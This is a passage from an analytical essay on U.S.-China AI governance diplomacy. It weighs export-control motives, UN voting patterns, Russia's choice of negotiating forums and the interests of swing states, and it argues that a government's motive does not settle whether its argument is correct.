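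*Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (2025) compares more than 40 policy and corporate documents from the United States and China to find risks and governance methods they could discuss. The comparison helps identify shared concerns but does not test why China appeals to consensus.

A proper test would count how often phrases such as "exclusive clubs" and "broad consensus" appeared in about fifteen years of Chinese statements on technology, before and after each American export control. It would compare any change with speeches by a country less affected by the chip controls. Even a clear increase would show only that China was responding to the controls, not that it was insincere.

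### The same test for the United States

If the United States rejects global governance to protect its freedom to use export controls, it would be expected to resist any body that could restrict its licensing decisions and to be more relaxed about bodies that could not. This fits its behaviour fairly well at the WTO, where it insists on judging its own security interests and has kept the Appellate Body without members.

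The explanation fits events at the UN less well. The United States voted against the members of the scientific panel, which has no power over chips. The Biden administration greatly expanded the controls while promoting AI norms at the UN, so a government can do both. The controls also cannot explain the change in American tone that the Stimson Center noticed between the Council meetings of 2024 and 2025, because they were in place the whole time.

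The Trump administration does support some international checks on dangerous technology. In September 2025, the day before Kratsios rejected centralized control, the United States announced an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention with an AI verification system. The Digital Watch Observatory includes this in its list of proposals.

Commercial interest and dislike of regulation explain the American refusal better. Basu quotes Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser, who said at the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026 that "we want to make sure the world uses the American AI stack", from chips upwards. A government with that aim has little reason to help a UN body write rules that might favour other suppliers. Basu also notes that diplomacy appears in the administration's AI plan mainly as a way to counter Chinese influence.

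The Biden officials who imposed the controls probably believed their military case, even if they also wanted to stay ahead, since they accepted that American companies would lose sales in a very large market. The later decision to license stronger chips for a share of the revenue fits that case badly, and is better explained by a wish to earn money, keep Chinese developers dependent on American products and gain something to trade in negotiations with Xi. This does not prove that the reasons given in 2022 were false, because a new president can give the same danger a lower priority.

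Wong and Fedasiuk recommend that their own government join multilateral talks on AI to protect American security and companies. They see much the same motives in Beijing. The Chinese scholar Xiao Qian describes the general pattern without singling out either country, writing in *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness* that governance is now "also about managing strategic advantage".

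### Russia and the countries that want both suppliers

Russia puts more effort into deciding where states negotiate than into asking for access to technology, even though it faces broader Western technology controls than China does. It demands consensus in the Geneva weapons talks but relied on a majority vote for its own AI resolution in New York. A wish to control the outcome explains both choices better than a belief in consensus or a need for chips.

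Other governments want to buy from both the United States and China. *Toward Responsible and Beneficial AI* (2025) describes India and Brazil as "swing states" that seek concessions from each side. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that countries such as South Korea, Singapore and India gain influence because the great powers cannot verify each other's AI systems or promises. A trusted third country could certify a system or carry proposals between the two sides. These governments support inclusive rules partly to avoid choosing a supplier.

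Their votes fit that explanation fairly well. Brazil abstained on China's peaceful-uses resolution in 2022 but supported it in 2024, the year it finished chairing two supplier groups. India abstained both times. Argentina went from abstaining to voting against it after a change of president, which suggests that domestic politics can matter more than any American chip rule.

Some poorer countries fear dependence on any foreign supplier. The Stimson Center reports that in the 2025 Council debate, Guyana and Somalia warned of "digital colonialism", and Algeria did not want Africa to become a "lab rat" for new technologies. A country can become as dependent on Chinese models and data centres as on American ones, so such complaints don't necessarily show support for Beijing.

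In July 2026, 29 countries signed the agreement founding China's AI organisation, so Basu's claim two months earlier that developing countries had not backed China's proposed institutions is out of date. His broader point still holds, because a government can join for the training and cheap technology without wanting Chinese-style control of information.

### Why a motive does not settle the argument

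Even if China made all its complaints to weaken controls that hurt it, they could still be right, and they should be checked against the evidence. American rules do apply to factories in countries that never agreed to them, whatever Fu Cong hopes to gain by objecting. Similarly, advanced chips can help to design weapons even if American officials also want to protect a commercial lead.

SIPRI reports that in the 2024 debate on peaceful uses, some states more or less openly attributed the resolution to China's grievance about Western trade restrictions. In an objection published by New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade, the country's delegate argued that the resolution would undermine the supplier groups. This objection is more useful because it can be checked against evidence. SIPRI found few if any signs that the resolutions had harmed the groups' work, and considered Russia's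 invasion of Ukraine far more damaging.

A government's motive matters when others have to take its word. China gives no figures for its claim about refused licences, and the United States may rely on intelligence that it will not publish. Listeners have good reason to ask what each government stands to gain. They should ask the same about promises, because a government that supports a rule only out of self-interest may drop it when its interests change.

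Even insincere arguments can affect the governments that make them. *The United Nations Security Council in the Age of AI Conflict* (2026), from NYU's Center on International Cooperation, argues that when states repeat a principle in the Council and the Assembly, positions that conflict with it become harder to defend and the principle may eventually contribute to international law. Maletta and Su advise other governments to ask China how it reconciles equal access to technology with its own unilateral controls. Japan, whose manufacturers need Chinese rare earths, could quote Fu Cong when asking that question.
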